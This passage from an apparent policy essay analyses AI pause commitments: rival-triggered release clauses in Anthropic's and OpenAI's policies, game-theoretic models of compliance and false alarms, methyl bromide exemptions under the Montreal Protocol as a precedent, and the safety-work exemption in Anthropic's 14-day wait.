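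In an April revision, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so even where the promises don't apply. But in July it narrowed its definition of a highly capable model. If AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, and its promises to delay would not apply.

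Anthropic's supporters and critics disagree about how much of this was new. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a person who had pushed for the change wrote that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The writer accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter replied that it would have been odd for the earlier promise to delay to contain an unspoken exception for cases where rivals didn't delay.

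OpenAI added a clause of this kind to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, in April 2025. OpenAI might relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause covered safeguards, not stopping training, but the drafters of a pause could copy its conditions.

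The two clauses treat uncertainty in opposite ways. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so when it can't tell what they are doing, it may go ahead. OpenAI had to confirm that a rival had changed the risks before it could relax its safeguards, so when in doubt it would keep them. OpenAI's approach is better suited to a pause, because companies will rarely have good evidence about one another. Anthropic itself warns that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

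Neither company faces any penalty for using its clause, beyond some embarrassment. Anthropic did include one procedural hurdle in version 3.0. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve the risk report. By Rosendorff and Milner's reasoning, the clauses are probably still too easy to use, because a company that wanted to train would have little reason not to invoke its clause at the first plausible sign that a rival was catching up.

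### One defector releases everyone

Critics object that rival-triggered clauses give the least careful developer control over the others. In June, Tech Trenches made this point about Anthropic's conditional pledge. In December, it complained that Anthropic had since dropped the condition about rivals but still decided for itself when its delay would end.

Häggström, who writes about AI risk, objects on moral grounds in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He attacks Amodei for proposing that everyone wait 60 to 90 days while having Anthropic wait only 14 days on its own. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. He estimates that Anthropic's waits would gain 84 days in total if six more generations of models separated today's AI from one that nobody could stop. That figure is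 generous because it assumes no progress happens during the waits.

Anthropic could reply that a longer wait would gain little if rivals used the time to overtake it. That depends on how fast rivals would go without Anthropic to follow, which nobody knows. Anthropic delayed its pretraining in November although its policy didn't clearly require it to, which suggests that a rival-triggered clause doesn't prevent unilateral restraint.

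In the five-company model, the critics are right about the harm the clause can do. If one company trains, the other four still receive 2 each by continuing to pause, but a clause that releases them all leaves everyone with 0. The drafters could instead release the others only when two companies train, because the remaining three would then be worse off pausing than with no pause. But the first company to break the pause would go unpunished, and each of the five would want to be that company. The threat to resume deters breaches, so making the clause harder to trigger weakens the deterrent.

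### False alarms

A clause can also release companies by mistake. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter published a model of a cartel whose members can see the market price but not each other's output. A low price might mean that a member is secretly selling more than it promised, or just that demand is weak.

In Green and Porter's model, cartel members agree that whenever the price falls below a set level, they will all produce more for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. This threat deters every member from cheating. Price wars still break out sometimes because demand falls. Every member knows that weak demand probably caused the low price, but if they ignored it, cheating would become profitable.

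AI companies would be in much the same position if they had to judge whether their rivals were complying from an inspector's suspicions or a surprisingly good new product. Suppose the chance of a false alarm is 10% in a quarter when everybody complies, and a real breach would raise the chance of an alarm to 90%. If one alarm ends the pause for good, a pause that nobody breaks has only a 43% chance of lasting two years.

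A temporary suspension of the pause does better if it is long enough. With the payoffs and discount factor used for the fee, allowing unrestricted training for one quarter after each alarm would not deter a breach. A company that breaches gains 3 immediately and expects to lose only about 2.3 from the suspension that is likely to follow. If the suspension lasts two quarters, the expected loss rises to 3.5, so the company complies. The companies would then spend about 83% of the time pausing, and the pause would resume after each false alarm.

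However, AI companies would come out of each suspension of the pause with stronger models, so it would be safer to investigate an alarm before releasing anyone from it. But an investigation gives a real cheat more time. If it delayed the response by one quarter, the critical discount factor for a universal pause would rise from 0.375 to 0.612, just above the 0.6 assumed here, and the pause would fail. Investigators would therefore have to decide within weeks.

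### Methyl bromide

The exemptions for methyl bromide are among the few that shrank almost to nothing while the restriction stayed in force. Farmers injected this gas into the soil to kill pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops, but it damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, industrialised countries agreed to stop producing and importing the gas by 2005, and developing countries by 2015.

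The treaty allowed exemptions for "critical" uses. According to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use qualified only if losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user had no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment. The parties also expected anyone who received an exemption to keep looking for alternatives that would eventually make it unnecessary.

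A farmer needed international approval for an exemption, not just the support of their own government. American users applied to the EPA, and the US government reviewed their requests and nominated an amount to the other parties to the treaty. An international technical panel, TEAP, assessed the nominations in reports such as *Evaluation of Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide Submitted in 2024* (2024). The parties then decided together how much to allow for each use. Each round took up to three years.

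The American amounts in the table come from the EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. The tonnages are approximate and use the 1991 baseline of 25,528 tonnes from the EPA's *Other Regulatory Information*.

| Year | US request, as a share of 1991 use | Amount the parties allowed | Approximate tonnes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39% | 37% | 9,400 |
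| 2006 | 35% | 32% | 8,200 |
| 2007 | 29% | 26% | 6,600 |
| 2008 | 23% | 21% | 5,400 |
| 2009 | 19.5% | 16.7% | 4,300 |

The parties cut each request by between 5% and 14%, so most of the decline came from the United States asking for less each year. A decade after the supposed end date, the EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015) still authorised more methyl bromide for 2016. By then other countries' requests were shrinking too. For 2022, two decisions published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat allowed Australia, Argentina and Canada a total of about 44 tonnes, less than 0.5% of what the United States alone had received for 2005. Australia's allowance for strawberry plants then halved from 28.98 tonnes to 14.49 tonnes for 2023.

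The exemption's first years were much less impressive, because it seems to have interrupted a decline in US use of methyl bromide. PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides, points out that the United States had already cut its use to 30% of the baseline by 2002, a year ahead of schedule. It blames the Bush administration for pressing for exemptions from 2004, partly on behalf of Florida's tomato growers. The parties allowed the country 37% of the baseline for 2005, which was above its 2002 level, though users could meet part of that from existing stocks.

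It is hard to say how much the exemption's design contributed to the later decline, because better substitutes would have reduced demand under almost any rules. The same treaty also exempts methyl bromide used to treat goods for quarantine or before shipment. According to UNEP's *Methyl bromide*, users of that exemption have to report what they use but face no reduction schedule. This use has not fallen nearly as much, partly because importing countries often require the treatment. Still, the comparison suggests that a yearly limit and having to reapply each time put pressure on users that a standing exemption doesn't.

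The treaty also has a small emergency exemption of up to 20 tonnes. An AI pause could copy this by letting a company do a small amount of extra training at short notice, for example to repair a dangerous flaw in a model already in use. A fixed allowance would suit AI better than the full procedure, because a company could train several generations of models during a three-year round of applications.

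The parties have also had to defend their technical panel. In 2023 and 2024 they formally described its reports as independent and wrote that all parties should "strive to respect" the results. The panel only advises, and the parties probably issued this reminder because some governments had not always followed its advice.

### What a useful exemption would need

These cases suggest six features that an outsider could check before a pause began. Each has a drawback.

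| Feature | What an outsider could check | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Whether two reviewers with the same application reach the same answer | Companies learn to write applications that fit the criteria |
| An independent grantor | Who appoints and pays the people who decide | Outsiders know less about the work and have to see trade secrets |
| A cap on the total | Whether all exempt runs together stay below a published amount of computing power | Companies fight over shares, and an urgent request may come too late |
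| An expiry date | Whether the exempt work stops on that date | Companies rush their work or lobby for an extension |
| A cost to the user | Whether the company paid before it trained | Rich companies can afford exemptions that poor ones can't |
| Shared results | Whether the findings appear by a deadline | Rivals and developers outside the pause may use them to build stronger models |

Published criteria help the least on their own. Small oil refineries seeking exemptions from the American biofuel rule faced a published hardship test, but officials applied it in four different ways in about a decade. thezvi worries that a company could satisfy any risk-report requirement if it set out to. It matters more that whoever grants exemptions is independent, because they have to reject applications that fit the wording of the criteria but not their purpose.

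The cap and the expiry date work best together. Companies would treat their share of the cap as property if it never expired, and officials could keep granting new exemptions as old ones ended if there were no cap on the total. A cap that falls every year, as it did for methyl bromide, also discourages companies from relying on the exemption. But methyl bromide had substitutes, and a company that wants a frontier model may not accept a less capable one.

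Companies can be required to give something up in return for an exemption. The producers who kept filming during the actors' strike had to accept the union's terms. AI companies could pay money, and officials could hold an auction if the cap allowed only one exemption. In the five-company model, a permanent exemption is worth 8 per period to its holder, while the others receive 2 each. If the winner's bid went to the four companies that paused, each of the five would be willing to bid up to 4.8 per period, and all of them would end up with 3.2. That is more than the 2.24 they would expect after lobbying for the same exemption, because the losers would receive the money that would otherwise go to lobbyists, but less than the 5 from a pause with no exemption. An auction would also probably give the exemption to the company with the most to gain from training, which may be the one the others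 least want to get ahead.

The features can conflict. An independent grantor needs time to judge an application, while a company in an emergency needs an answer quickly. A company that has to share its results gets less from the exemption, so it will be willing to pay only a lower fee. Drafters would have to decide whether an exemption is for emergencies or for research that benefits everyone. A fee and a short expiry date matter most in emergencies, while independent approval and shared results matter more for research.

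### The safety exemption in Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts alignment, security and safety work. This probably makes the rule easier to keep, because staff who wanted to use a new model to look for its flaws would otherwise have a good argument for breaking the rule.

The exemption does poorly on most of the six features. Anthropic has named the kinds of work that are exempt but has published no test for projects that would make a model both safer and more capable. No independent body grants exemptions, either. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei writes in his essay that an evaluator could judge where the line falls, but mentions nobody who checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model. METR's staff at Anthropic may have enough access to do this, but it isn't clear that anyone has asked them to.

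There is also no cap on how much exempt work Anthropic may do with the new model. The amount is likely to grow, because Anthropic is moving more than 100 people into safety and security. They include several of its most senior capability leads, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is good for safety research, but these leads are also the most likely to notice that a safety finding would improve the next model.

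The exemption becomes irrelevant after two weeks because the restriction itself ends, and Anthropic may then use the model for anything. Anthropic gives up nothing by using the exemption and has no duty to share what it learns. Amodei wants other companies to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the company has published many, but it can choose which ones to publish and when.

Most of this is excusable for a voluntary two-week rule at one company. No rival has agreed to anything in return, so Anthropic can't cheat anyone by stretching the exemption, and an outside approval process could take longer than the wait. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could easily improve the rule by logging every job that uses the new model during the 14 days, letting METR read the log, and publishing a summary. This would show how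 much of the exempt work was plainly safety research and how much was disputed, which lawmakers will need to know if they consider a longer wait.

These gaps would matter much more if Congress imposed a 60-to-90-day wait, with the same exemption, on every frontier developer. A company that defined safety research broadly could use its newest model during the wait while a stricter rival held back. The rival would then have good reason to loosen its own definition, and the wait might soon restrict only work that nobody could describe as safety research. A law would therefore need at least an independent judge of disputed projects and a limit on computing power for exempt work.
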